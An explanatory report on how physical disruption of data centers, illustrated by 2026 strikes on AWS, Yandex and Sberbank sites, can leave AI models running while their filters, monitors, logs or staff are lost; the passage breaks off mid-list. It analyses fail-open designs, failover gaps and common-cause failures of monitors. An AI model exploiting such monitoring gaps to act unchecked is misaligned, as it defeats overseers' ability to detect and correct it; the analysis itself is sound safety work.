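# Physical disruption of AI computing sites as a risk to safety

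## What runs at an AI computing site and which safeguards depend on it

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers, which are buildings full of specialised chips. These sites need electricity, cooling, network connections and staff. Physical disruption is damage to a data center, or the loss of anything it needs, from attack, accident or weather. It already happens in wartime. In 2026, Iranian drones struck data centers of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the Gulf, and Ukrainian drones struck those of the Russian internet company Yandex, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

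If a fire or missile hits a site where an AI model is running, the model may stop, in which case its users lose a service but the model does nothing that needs monitoring. It may carry on at another site under the same checks, in which case it is about as safe as before. Or it may carry on, at the damaged site or elsewhere, with some of those checks missing. Only this third outcome makes the model less safe, so the risk to AI safety depends on whether physical disruption causes it and how severe it is.

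A safeguard is anything that keeps an AI system's behavior within limits, from software that blocks dangerous answers to human review. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish little about what their safeguards do when a building loses power. Direct evidence is therefore thin, and much of the reasoning has to draw on cloud providers' manuals and on older industries with longer experience of failure.

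### Training, inference and the buildings they happen in

Making a model, called training, and using it, called inference, are separate jobs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the most computationally intensive stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During that stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gradually change. Later stages refine the model and teach it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. During inference, someone might ask the finished model to plan a trip, and chips run the request through the weights to produce an itinerary.

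A power failure during training delays a model that the public does not yet use. If the power fails during inference, people stop getting answers, and AI agents may stop halfway through a task. Agents are models equipped with tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The distinction between training and public use is not sharp, because companies also use models internally, and Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know particularly little about how companies safeguard those models.

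An AI product can include more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. Some safeguards are in the model's weights. Training has made the model tend to refuse certain requests, and that tendency stays with the weights wherever they are moved. Other safeguards are programs or people outside the model, and a physical event can separate them from it.

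Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, group their data centers in a way meant to contain such events. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a place in the world with several availability zones, and a zone as one or more data centers with their own power and networking. Zones in one region can be up to about 100 kilometers apart, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. That is far enough that one flood should not reach two of them, but close enough to keep copies of data synchronized within milliseconds. AWS lists power and water failures, cut fiber, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods as shared hazards that justify this separation. It does not list deliberate attack, and an attacker can choose more than one target.

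Not every data center belongs to a general cloud of this kind. Some companies build sites purely for AI, while other sites host email and payments. Martin notes that two of the Yandex sites ran AI alongside those services.

Every large site also has a control plane, the systems that start, stop, configure and authorize everything else. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes it from the data plane, which does the actual work. For example, the control plane launches a rented computer, which then runs as part of the data plane. AWS expects the control plane to fail more often because it is more complex, so it follows the principle in its *Static stability* that machines already running should keep running even when nobody can create, modify or delete machines.

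This principle is good engineering for an online shop, but it is less reassuring for an AI model, which could keep answering after its operators have lost the usual means of reconfiguring or deleting the machines it runs on. AWS is describing ordinary cloud computing, though, and an AI developer can build a stop switch that does not depend on the control plane. The principle is a reason to ask each developer whether it could still stop its models if the control plane failed, but it does not show that any developer would be unable to.

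### What each safeguard needs

The safeguards around a model, like the model itself, need chips and buildings to run. The table lists the main safeguards. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, so the middle column is mostly inferred from what each safeguard does.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What its loss looks like |
|---|---|---|
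| Real-time monitors: software or people that watch what a model does and can raise an alarm or stop it | Computing power, a live feed from the model, a working alarm channel | The model answers as usual, and no alarm sounds whatever it does |
| Input and output filters: software that blocks harmful requests and answers | Chips for separate classifier models, a fast link to the main model, a copy of the filter wherever the request lands | Harmful requests or answers get through, or the service refuses everything |
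| Logs: records of what the model did and who used it | Storage, power, network | A gap in the record, which investigators may find only later |
| Tests before release | Spare chips, expert staff, time | Nothing on the day; later, a new or altered model goes out with less testing |
| On-call staff | People whom an alert can reach, and working logins and screens for them | Alarms sound and nobody acts, or someone acts late |
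| Outside oversight: what regulators, inspectors, independent evaluators and the public can see | Access to models and records, and company staff with time to answer | Outsiders rely on old information or on the company's word |

Filters are the clearest example of a safeguard that depends on hardware. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a manual for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, describes classification models that run alongside the main model and examine each request and answer. Bengio and colleagues list the extra computing power as one of the drawbacks of filters. After a disruption, the filter and the model it checks may both need the same scarce chips. More is at stake with agents, because the checks cover actions as well as words. Microsoft offers controls at four points: the user's request, the agent's proposed use of a tool, what the tool sends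 back, and the final answer.

Other safeguards depend on people. In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the protections it had switched on for a more dangerous class of model. The main ones were classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs, but Anthropic also vetted by hand the users it exempted from them, paid outsiders to find ways around its defenses and to watch for leaked credentials, and prepared to respond quickly to new weaknesses. An outage can stop these people from working even if the software survives it. Bengio and colleagues cite an analogy from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from reaching work.

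Disruption takes longer to undermine testing and outside oversight. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group METR among the organizations that have tested its models. A day-long outage hardly affects that work, but a shortage of chips or staff lasting months could disrupt it.

The effect of losing a safeguard depends on which one is lost. A filter blocks harmful answers, so they get through when it is gone. Monitoring supports detection and escalation more than it reduces risk directly, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Losing a monitor therefore does not make a model misbehave, but it lets misbehavior run longer before anyone notices. This matters little for a chatbot that answers homework questions and more for an agent with access to a company's systems. Bengio and colleagues report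 that people still get past safeguards at a high rate, so a disruption removes only partial protection. That makes the loss of any one safeguard less serious, but it also gives less reason to expect the others to cover the gap.

### How checks fail

A broken check fails open if the activity it was checking continues, and fails closed if that activity stops. Many electronic doors on fire escapes fail open, unlocking when the power is cut so that people can get out. Railway signals fail closed. According to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*, from the late nineteenth century engineers built them so that a broken wire made the signal show "stop".

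The term "fail-safe" doesn't specify what stays safe. A door that unlocks when it fails lets the people inside escape, but it doesn't keep burglars out. Under the glossary definition from NIST, the US standards institute, a fail-safe system can protect life and property when it fails and still suffer a security compromise. IEEE distinguishes fail-safe design from redundancy, because a backup makes failure less likely but no safer when it happens.

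Failing closed can also do harm when users cannot wait, so the designer has to weigh that harm against the risk of failing open. In the example from Instrumentation Tools' *Safety-critical systems*, a broken infusion pump can stop and alert a nurse because the patient can wait long enough for someone to come. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a less defensible reason for failing open: designers want the product to "fail functional" to reduce administration and support costs. MITRE adds that this gives administrators a false sense of security.

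Two large providers document that requests can go through unfiltered when their AI filters are unavailable. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request goes through without it. The response still carries the usual success code, and only an error message in one of its fields shows that it wasn't filtered. Google Cloud's Model Armor screens requests to Google's Gemini models and the answers they give. According to *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, hits an error, or isn't offered in the region concerned.

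These are design choices. In another Google product, the customer can set the same filter to fail open or fail closed, and closed is the default, according to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*. Neither company mentions fire or attack in these pages, but damage to a site could make a filter unreachable. This evidence covers only products for business customers and does not show what AI developers do with models they run themselves. A model without its filter also still has whatever restraint its training gave it.

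Failover is switching work from a failed site to a working one, as a laptop switches to its battery when someone pulls out the plug. The official US definition in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* specifies that the switch is automatic, "typically without human intervention or warning". Failover is meant to be fast, but nobody may check whether the standby site has the same safeguards. If a request lands in a region without Model Armor, Google's filter, it continues unscreened. If the region has Model Armor but lacks the customer's own filter settings, the request fails with an error. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* for August 2026 also mention features that some regions lack unless the customer lets data cross borders.

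Degraded operation is the period when a service runs with some of its capacity or safeguards missing. A car on its narrow spare wheel, for example, can get home slowly but shouldn't be driven on the motorway. Engineers often plan for degraded operation by deciding in advance which functions to drop. NIST's *fail soft* entry describes the selective shutdown of non-essential functions after a failure. If the plan for an AI service doesn't count monitors as essential, they may be shut down while the service keeps running.

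The scale of the damage is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A site that burns down fails closed, because the models running there stop. Partial damage can be more dangerous, since the chips that run a model may survive while the hardware for its filter, log storage or connection to night-shift staff does not.

### Lost service, slower development and reduced safety

Discussions of attacks on data centers often conflate three harms: lost service, slower AI development and reduced safety. Lost service is the most visible. After the strikes on Yandex, for example, Russians had trouble sending emails and making payments. Slower development harms whoever hoped to build better models, and it can last for years if the chips are hard to replace. For reduced safety, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) usefully distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system resists human oversight, from passive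 loss of control, in which people are unable to monitor or correct it. Physical disruption can cause passive loss of control even if the model has no tendency to resist anyone.

Harm to service and harm to safety can move in opposite directions. A total outage is worst for service but leaves no running model to worry about, while a filter that fails open harms only safety, and customers notice nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes something close to the second case, although the cause was not physical. The service worked, but without a safeguard that Anthropic considered important. The company later raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed that February from very low to low. By Anthropic's own estimate, then, the gap mattered but was not catastrophic, and an outage that briefly disabled one filter would presumably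 be no more serious.

### Hacking and the theft of weights

Hackers work through software and can leave a building untouched. Stealing a model's weights means copying the file that contains the model, and the owner may keep running the original without noticing. Bombing a data center does not give anyone a copy. Bengio and colleagues explain that weight theft worries people because a thief could remove the safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. They knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

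Physical disruption, digital intrusion and theft can overlap. A digital intruder can physically disrupt a site by interfering with its power or cooling. Physical damage can also weaken the defenses against theft. Anthropic's 2025 report treats its security measures separately from its filters. The security measures include limits on how fast data can leave and a rule that two people must approve certain actions, and these too need working machines and people whom colleagues can reach. One event may therefore disable protections that seem independent, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

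A breach also does more damage when a safeguard is already missing. The Next Web reports that in April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key giving access to its models. For roughly two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, running without the classifiers that would have blocked dangerous biological content. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip after the access had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it.

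## Attacks and outages at data centers so far

AWS lost its whole Bahrain region in 2026, one availability zone at a time, even though the zones were separated to prevent such a loss. Customers who kept their only copy of any data there will not get it back.

Attacks on data centers became much more frequent in 2026. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental harm of wars, cites a conservative estimate of 27 wartime attacks by October 17, 2026. The group puts the number of data centers worldwide at more than 12,000, or about 440 for every attack. That average is a poor guide to the risk at any particular site because the attacks are concentrated in two wars.

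Microsoft reported in 2022 that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets, as CEOBS notes. The Gulf strikes of March 2026 were therefore probably not the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict, a belief relayed in Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The 2026 strikes do seem to be new in targeting large commercial clouds, where banks, taxi apps and sometimes armies rent the same infrastructure.

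### The Gulf

Iranian drones struck AWS data centers in the first days of March, in retaliation for a joint US-Israeli military campaign. Two sites in the UAE took direct hits, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged equipment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software suffered outages across the region. AWS immediately warned that recovery would take a long time because the damage was physical. It reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

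*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a strike on March 11 also hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, an Iranian bank. CSIS judged the damage to the AWS sites "moderate" and the disruption extensive.

"Moderate" now looks too mild. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On September 15, about six months after the first strikes, AWS told customers in two announcements which data it could not recover (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). In the UAE, it gave up on data stored only in one of the region's three zones and was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, it gave up on all data stored only in that region. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as data from two facilities, which understates the loss of a whole region.

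AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread over multiple zones and exceeded what its redundancy design could withstand. Zones are close enough together to keep their data synchronized, so the same war can reach all of them.

Many customers had copies elsewhere, which limited the loss. According to the AWS statement in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, most had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still readable. AWS has given no date for reopening in Bahrain. It promised its next update for early 2027, nearly a year after the first strike, and said only that news on the UAE would come "in the coming months".

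Of the cases here, the Gulf strikes came closest to disrupting a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, though the link is only a possibility and a fairly weak one. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Claude for some intelligence functions. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers support enemy military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment, and Kahn says nobody knows whether the strikes affected US military computing. Kahn also doesn't say that the military's use of Claude runs on data centers in the Gulf, and AWS has regions in many parts of the world.

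### Ukraine and Russia

In late September 2026, Russia damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and equipment belonging to two large telecom companies, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. One strike, on September 23, cut fixed-line internet to about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia justified its bombing by arguing that Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site, according to Morales (2026) in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Some Ukrainian firms responded by moving their data abroad.

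Ukraine responded two weeks later by attacking Yandex, which has six data centers. On the night of October 7, drones started a fire at the Sasovo data center, and Yandex shut the site down. On October 9, drones damaged part of a second site, in Kaluga. Over the following weekend, they hit a third, in Vladimir, which also shut down completely. Yandex said that its remaining infrastructure was unstable and that the cloud was running in "emergency mode", which this report classifies as degraded operation.

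Yandex lost less than the three sites' combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, because Kaluga kept running in part. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts Kaluga at 63 megawatts, more than half the total. Yandex entirely lost the other two sites, which held its AI supercomputers.

Most Russians experienced the strikes as failures of everyday services. They had trouble opening their email, booking taxis, ordering food and paying with Yandex Pay, and some said all their money was frozen. Yandex's voice assistant Alice stopped working in some homes, along with the smart devices connected to it. The outages also affected Yandex's cloud customers, who numbered about 64,000 in mid-2026. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, lists problems with news sites, a restaurant chain's app, an airport's services and, more worryingly, continuous glucose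 monitoring for people with diabetes. Taxi and food orders failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and people reported similar trouble in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia.

After the third strike, Yandex advised cloud customers to consider other recovery plans rather than rely only on switching between parts of its cloud. The problem is the same as in Bahrain. Failover works well when a single site fails by chance, but much less well when an attacker is striking a company's sites one after another, because the standby site may be hit next.

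#### How long Yandex took to recover

On October 9, Yandex said it was "very difficult" to predict when it would have the equipment working again. It had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости, but engineers were still bringing services back in November.

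Stored files took longer to restore. CNews' *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026) reports that 96% of the data on Yandex Disk, which stores people's photos and documents, was accessible again by October 28. The figure reached 99.99% only by December 2, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Most files that would not open in October were therefore only temporarily inaccessible. For anyone who needs a record urgently, such as an investigator who wants an AI model's logs, an eight-week delay may do almost as much harm as losing the record.

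Businesses that rented Yandex's cloud fared worse than people who stored photos. On November 10, Yandex said it had restored access to about 97% of the cloud customer data affected by the strikes and that the rest was gone, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). ServerNews, a trade site, puts the loss at 2.84% of customer data on the platform, not just of the affected data, in *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). If much of the cloud escaped damage, the ServerNews figure would mean that far more data was lost.

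Yandex blamed the loss on critical damage to equipment and on customers who had kept no backups on the platform. It said customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing. That is plausible and matches what AWS reported from the Gulf, but Yandex has an interest in sharing the blame. On October 10, two days after the first strike, it had changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes and other attacks. It has since made backups the default.

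Yandex recovered much faster than AWS did in Bahrain, probably in part because three of its six sites were untouched and a fourth was partly working. It may also have had more reason to hurry, because its home market depended on the damaged sites, while AWS could send customers to its other regions. Even so, Yandex's operations were degraded for three weeks, and a filter or monitor that is down for that long is a far greater risk than one that is down for an afternoon.

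#### The strike on Sberbank

On October 14, drones hit a data center in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally. According to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story, some Russian commentators took the contrast with Yandex as proof that Sberbank protects its sites better.

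Few services may have failed because few were running at the Balakovo site. The Council on Foreign Relations says that the site was still under construction, and the supercomputer that Russian state media had announced for it was not due to start work until 2027. Part of the site may well have been in use, since Reuters calls it Russia's biggest data center, though Tom's Hardware says Yandex's Kaluga site is the biggest. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well any protection works.

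### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex uses its three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, to train its language models, among other things. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, the site that caught fire, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. For more than two weeks, Yandex did not say publicly what had happened to them.

On October 26 Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites. They were not yet back online, according to the Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The pair from Sasovo had by then been offline for at least 18 days and Galushkin for about 15, which shows that the loss of a working building can keep undamaged machines offline for weeks.

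The claim that nothing was damaged comes only from Yandex. It could easily be true, since a fire in one part of a large site may not reach the rest. But Yandex had reasons to report no damage. The machines run on Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model that sanctions make hard for Russia to replace, and admitting damage would have shown Ukraine that its strikes had worked. The Council on Foreign Relations predicted on October 16 that the strikes would probably set Russian AI back further, because Yandex would struggle to replace those chips. If Yandex's later statement is accurate, the setback is weeks or months of lost computing time rather than lost hardware.

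Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to Yandex who told Forbes Russia that the three machines do not depend on one another. Yandex could therefore restart each one wherever it found room, without waiting for the other two, which makes a quick return more plausible.

It is unclear whether the machines have returned to service and, if so, when. It is also unclear whether a training run was under way on October 8 and, if so, how much of it survived. YandexGPT, the company's language model, already had users, and there is no public record of whether it answered them throughout the emergency with all its filters in place. For safety, that gap is more important than the others.

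### Threats and outages away from the fighting

Outside the war zones, the evidence is mostly warnings. On October 18, 2026, arsonists tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, and some people there claimed that Russia had commissioned the attack. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely targeting equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, than the data center's computers. That makes it a poor example of an attack on computing, though a fire could have damaged the computers too.

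In the United States, the FBI has increased its contact with data center owners about physical and digital threats, according to security professionals in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. Experts have told a House subcommittee that the federal government should do more, and some sites have brought in robot security dogs. This shows that people are worried, but it doesn't show that anyone has come close to disabling an American site.

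In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. The campus's design is now reportedly under review. Because the site is meant for AI, this threat is more relevant to this report than most of the strikes that have happened so far.

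Data centers also fail without being attacked, and these failures matter because a filter that fails open does so whatever the cause. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, found in 2025 that 57% of major outages cost the operator more than $100,000 and that one in five cost more than $1 million. These figures measure cost and are of little use for judging safety. Skopenow (2026), a security vendor with an interest in making the risk look large, relays them along with a forecast by the research firm Forrester of at least two more multi-day outages at the largest cloud companies before the end of 2026. Forrester reasons that these companies are investing in new AI sites while older systems age. If so, the AI boom could make ordinary outages more likely even in peacetime.

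### How much of this involved frontier AI

None of these strikes is reported to have hit a site run by a frontier developer. Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's leading AI developers, but neither is at the frontier. Sberbank, which has an interest in making the gap look small, estimates that the two companies trail the leaders in the United States and China by up to nine months. A Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations puts Russia's lag at as much as three to five years. Either way, the strikes show how attacks affect a cloud company that also develops AI, but not how well a frontier developer's safeguards would work under attack.

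It is also unclear how much the attackers cared about AI. Reuters saw the Ukrainian strikes as part of a series that appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. President Volodymyr Zelensky said more simply that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centers and Ukraine had responded in kind. If that was the only reason, AI developers suffered because they shared buildings with email and payment services. If Reuters is right, sites that train or run important models will attract attacks for that reason, and the record so far understates the danger to them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told the news site Rest of World that he expects such attacks to become more common as AI becomes more significant. The use of Claude for military intelligence gives an enemy a reason to attack the sites that run it.

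The table sets the main cases side by side. Its last column is the thinnest.

| Event | Cause | Size | Time to restore | Permanent loss | Known effect on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bahrain, March–April 2026 | Drone strike near one site; a second zone failed in April | Whole region offline | Still offline in mid-September; next update due early 2027 | All data that existed only in the region | Unknown, including any effect on US military use of Claude |
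| AWS, UAE, March 2026 | Drone strikes on two sites | One of three zones beyond recovery | Work on the other two zones continued in mid-September | Data that existed only in one zone | Unknown, as in Bahrain |
| Ukrainian data centers, September 2026 | Russian strikes | At least six sites; about 100,000 households without fixed-line internet | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Yandex, October 8–11, 2026 | Ukrainian drone strikes | Three of six sites, with about 115 megawatts of capacity | Three weeks for key functions; about eight weeks for nearly all personal files | About 3% of cloud customer data | Alice failed in some homes; three supercomputers idle for at least two weeks |
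| Sberbank, October 14, 2026 | Ukrainian drone strike | One site, reportedly under construction | No interruption, according to Sberbank | Unclear | Services normal, according to Sberbank; effect on the planned supercomputer unclear |

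## Models that keep running after their monitors fail

A model can keep running after its monitor fails if the two depend on different equipment. Developers run a popular model at several sites so that customers still get answers when one site fails. They have less commercial reason to do the same for the monitor, or for the storage that holds the logs it reads, because customers never see either. Frontier developers don't publish where they keep these systems, so outsiders cannot tell how often a model runs at more sites than its monitor does.

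### From a lost site to an unchecked model

Suppose a fire destroys a building that holds the monitor and some of the chips running the model. After a brief interruption, failover sends requests to a copy of the model in another city. That copy answers them and forwards each exchange to the monitor for checking, as usual, but gets no reply. If an engineer had set the model to wait for the monitor's approval, it stops answering and customers complain. If the engineer had let it carry on after a short wait, the check has failed open, and customers don't notice that the model is running unmonitored.

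Staff may also not notice that a monitor has been destroyed, because a working monitor is silent too when it has nothing to report. A second program can detect the loss by checking every few seconds whether the monitor still responds, but a fire could destroy both if they are in the same building.

Losing a model and its monitor together can be safer than losing only the monitor, because a destroyed model cannot keep running unchecked. This holds even for a large service if every site has its own monitor. Destroying a site removes both its copy of the model and its monitor, and requests move to another site where the monitor still works. The remaining risk is that the extra traffic overloads that second monitor.

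A model that runs at several sites can outlast its monitor if the monitor is at only one of them. Suppose a model runs at five sites, one of which also holds the only monitor. A disaster that destroys one site at random has a one in five chance of destroying the monitor, which would leave the model running unmonitored at the other four. Adding a sixth or seventh site would make the service more reliable, but not the monitor.

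Even total loss has a cost for safety, because it may destroy the logs too.

### Yandex Cloud on October 11, 2026

On the day of the third strike on Yandex, some customers' programs could still run while the usual tool for monitoring them was down. Two zones of Yandex Cloud and its monitoring system, Monium, were unavailable, according to the company's status page as relayed by ServerNews. Customers could still use databases and file storage, with some faults. The cloud's security services and AI Studio, through which customers use language models, were partly available. Part of Compute Cloud, which rents out virtual machines, was still working, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

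Monium is a general monitoring tool, so the outage is only an analogy for the loss of an AI monitor, even though it happened at an AI company. Yandex Cloud's *Monium* describes a platform that collects metrics, logs and traces (records of a request's path through a system), notifies users of problems and helps them investigate incidents. A tool like this can show that a program has slowed down or crashed. Judging whether a model's answer is dangerous is a different task, and Yandex may do it with other software that survived the outage.

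A customer could still have used Monium to build a check on an AI agent, such as an alert for an unusual number of requests. Monium accepts data from applications on any infrastructure, including outside Yandex's cloud, so a customer running an agent on its own undamaged servers could have lost its alerts that day while the agent kept working. There is no public report that this happened.

The outage may not have stopped all record-keeping. Yandex Cloud's *Observability tools for monitoring and logging* (2026) lists Audit Trails and Cloud Logging as services separate from Monium's metrics. If those two services kept working, customers lost their alerts but could reconstruct events later.

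It is also unclear which models were answering on October 11. Three days later, Yandex announced that most of its AI services were available again, Карымова (2026) reported in *Yandex Cloud* for the Russian state news site Vesti. The list included two versions of YandexGPT, the company's Alice models, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and the function for publishing AI agents to messaging apps and websites. Since Yandex described these services as restored, at least some of them had presumably been down. That would have been reassuring for safety, because a model that isn't running doesn't need a monitor. Yandex did not mention Monium in the announcement, so it remains unclear whether customers got their models back before their monitoring.

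Yandex Cloud had also suspended grants of additional computing resources, and its technical support was slow to answer, which made it harder for customers to rebuild their monitoring there. By October 23, customers could again create virtual machines and use AI Studio and the security services, according to Vesti.

Monium had also been partly unavailable for 23 hours and 25 minutes on September 29 and 30, before any drone arrived, according to Pingoru's *Is Yandex Cloud down?*, a copy of Yandex Cloud's status feed. Monitoring systems go down for ordinary reasons, so physical disruption adds to a risk that developers already have to manage.

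### Google Cloud on June 12, 2025

A software fault caused Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025, without damaging any buildings. The outage is still relevant here because Google explained in detail how its checks and some of its customers' monitoring failed together. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report in full.

Service Control, the core program of Google Cloud's policy check system, checks, among other things, that each outside request comes from an authorized sender who has not exceeded a quota. On May 29, Google added a new quota check. The company released the code one region at a time, a standard precaution, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it.

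That policy change, made at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, contained blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control could not properly handle the blanks, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

Google's engineers started working on the problem within two minutes, found the cause within ten, and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Recovery in one of the largest regions still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all used.

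For most users the system failed closed, meaning it refused their requests. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that tracks internet outages, found that Spotify's requests were steadily refused. Google's systems could still identify users but could not tell what they were allowed to do. Some copies of Service Control crashed and some treated the blank fields as a denial, but in some places requests for the fitness service Fitbit succeeded. ThousandEyes suggests several explanations, including that those regions were temporarily bypassing the failed quota checks. Because the refusals were mostly a by-product of crashing software, they are poor evidence that the same system would refuse requests after a different fault.

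Google said the primary failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure resources, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*. An AI model already running on rented machines could therefore have kept running while its operators, without a working control plane, struggled to restrict its access or start a replacement monitor.

Some of those operators would also have been poorly informed. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had disabled the infrastructure behind its status page. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too, which Google said left them "without a signal of the incident". They had to learn of the outage from their users or from someone else's monitoring.

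Google promised to keep its monitoring and communications working when Google Cloud is down. It also promised to redesign Service Control so that it "fails open" and keeps serving requests when one of its checks breaks.

### Choosing between failing open and failing closed

Whether that second promise is a good idea depends on what the broken check was for. If a quota check fails open, some customers exceed their computing limits for an hour or two, which does little harm compared with an outage of Spotify and thousands of other services. If a permissions check fails open, strangers could read private files, which would be far worse. Google presumably does not intend permissions checks to fail open, although its wording does not distinguish them from quota checks.

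For an AI service, a worked example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose five sites run a model, each serving 2 million requests an hour, and the only monitor is in a sixth building that loses power for 24 hours. The number of requests that arrive in that time is

5 × 2 million × 24 = 240 million.

In a 24-hour outage, the model answers all 240 million requests unmonitored if the monitor fails open, or answers none if it fails closed. Most outages are shorter. According to Pingoru, the typical Yandex Cloud incident of the past year lasted three hours, which would affect 30 million requests in this example. But the September fault in Monium lasted almost 24 hours.

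A developer choosing between the two has to compare the harm that unchecked requests would do with the value lost by refusing legitimate ones. Suppose one request in a million would do real harm that the monitor would have prevented. The 240 million requests then include 240 harmful ones. If the average answer is worth one cent to the person who asked for it, refusing everyone costs users $2.4 million. Failing open is then better only if the average harmful request does less than $10,000 of damage.

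A chatbot that helps with homework probably falls well below that line. An agent that can delete a company's records could easily exceed it, as could a model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon. The average is also misleading for such a model, because one answer could do more damage than all the others combined.

The inputs to this calculation are invented, and the harmful share is the hardest to estimate. It may also change during an outage. If people learn that a filter is down, those who want forbidden answers have a reason to ask then, and whoever caused the damage may be among the first to know. On the benefit side, an answer may be worth much more than a cent to someone using the model for urgent medical or emergency work.

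Companies face commercial pressure to fail open, letting requests through when a check breaks. When Google's check broke and requests failed, customers were furious and the company had to apologize and explain publicly. If the check had failed open, Google might have lost a little revenue, and few outsiders would have heard about it. An AI developer whose broken filter takes down its whole service will face similar pressure to let requests through next time, even though an unchecked request to an AI model can do more harm to others than an unpaid bill.

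Failing closed can also weaken safety indirectly. If monitor failures stop the service every month, managers will look for ways to run it without the monitor, and some customers will move to a competitor with fewer checks. A developer that wants its service to always fail closed therefore needs an especially reliable monitor.

When monitors fail, a developer can decide separately for each use whether to keep the model running. For example, it could let the chatbot continue and pause the agents, although stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems too. These decisions are part of designing the whole service.

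### Why a second monitor may not help much

Installing a second monitor makes monitoring more reliable, but less so if the same fault can disable both. If each monitor is down 1% of the time and the two fail independently, both are down together only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If they share a power supply, a login system or a piece of software, or are on the same street, common-cause failure can make joint outages much more frequent.

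Reliability engineers estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Let *q* be the probability that a given monitor is down at any moment, and let β (beta) be the share of its failures that come from a cause that takes out both monitors. There are then two ways for both to be down:

- A shared cause has disabled both, with probability β*q*.
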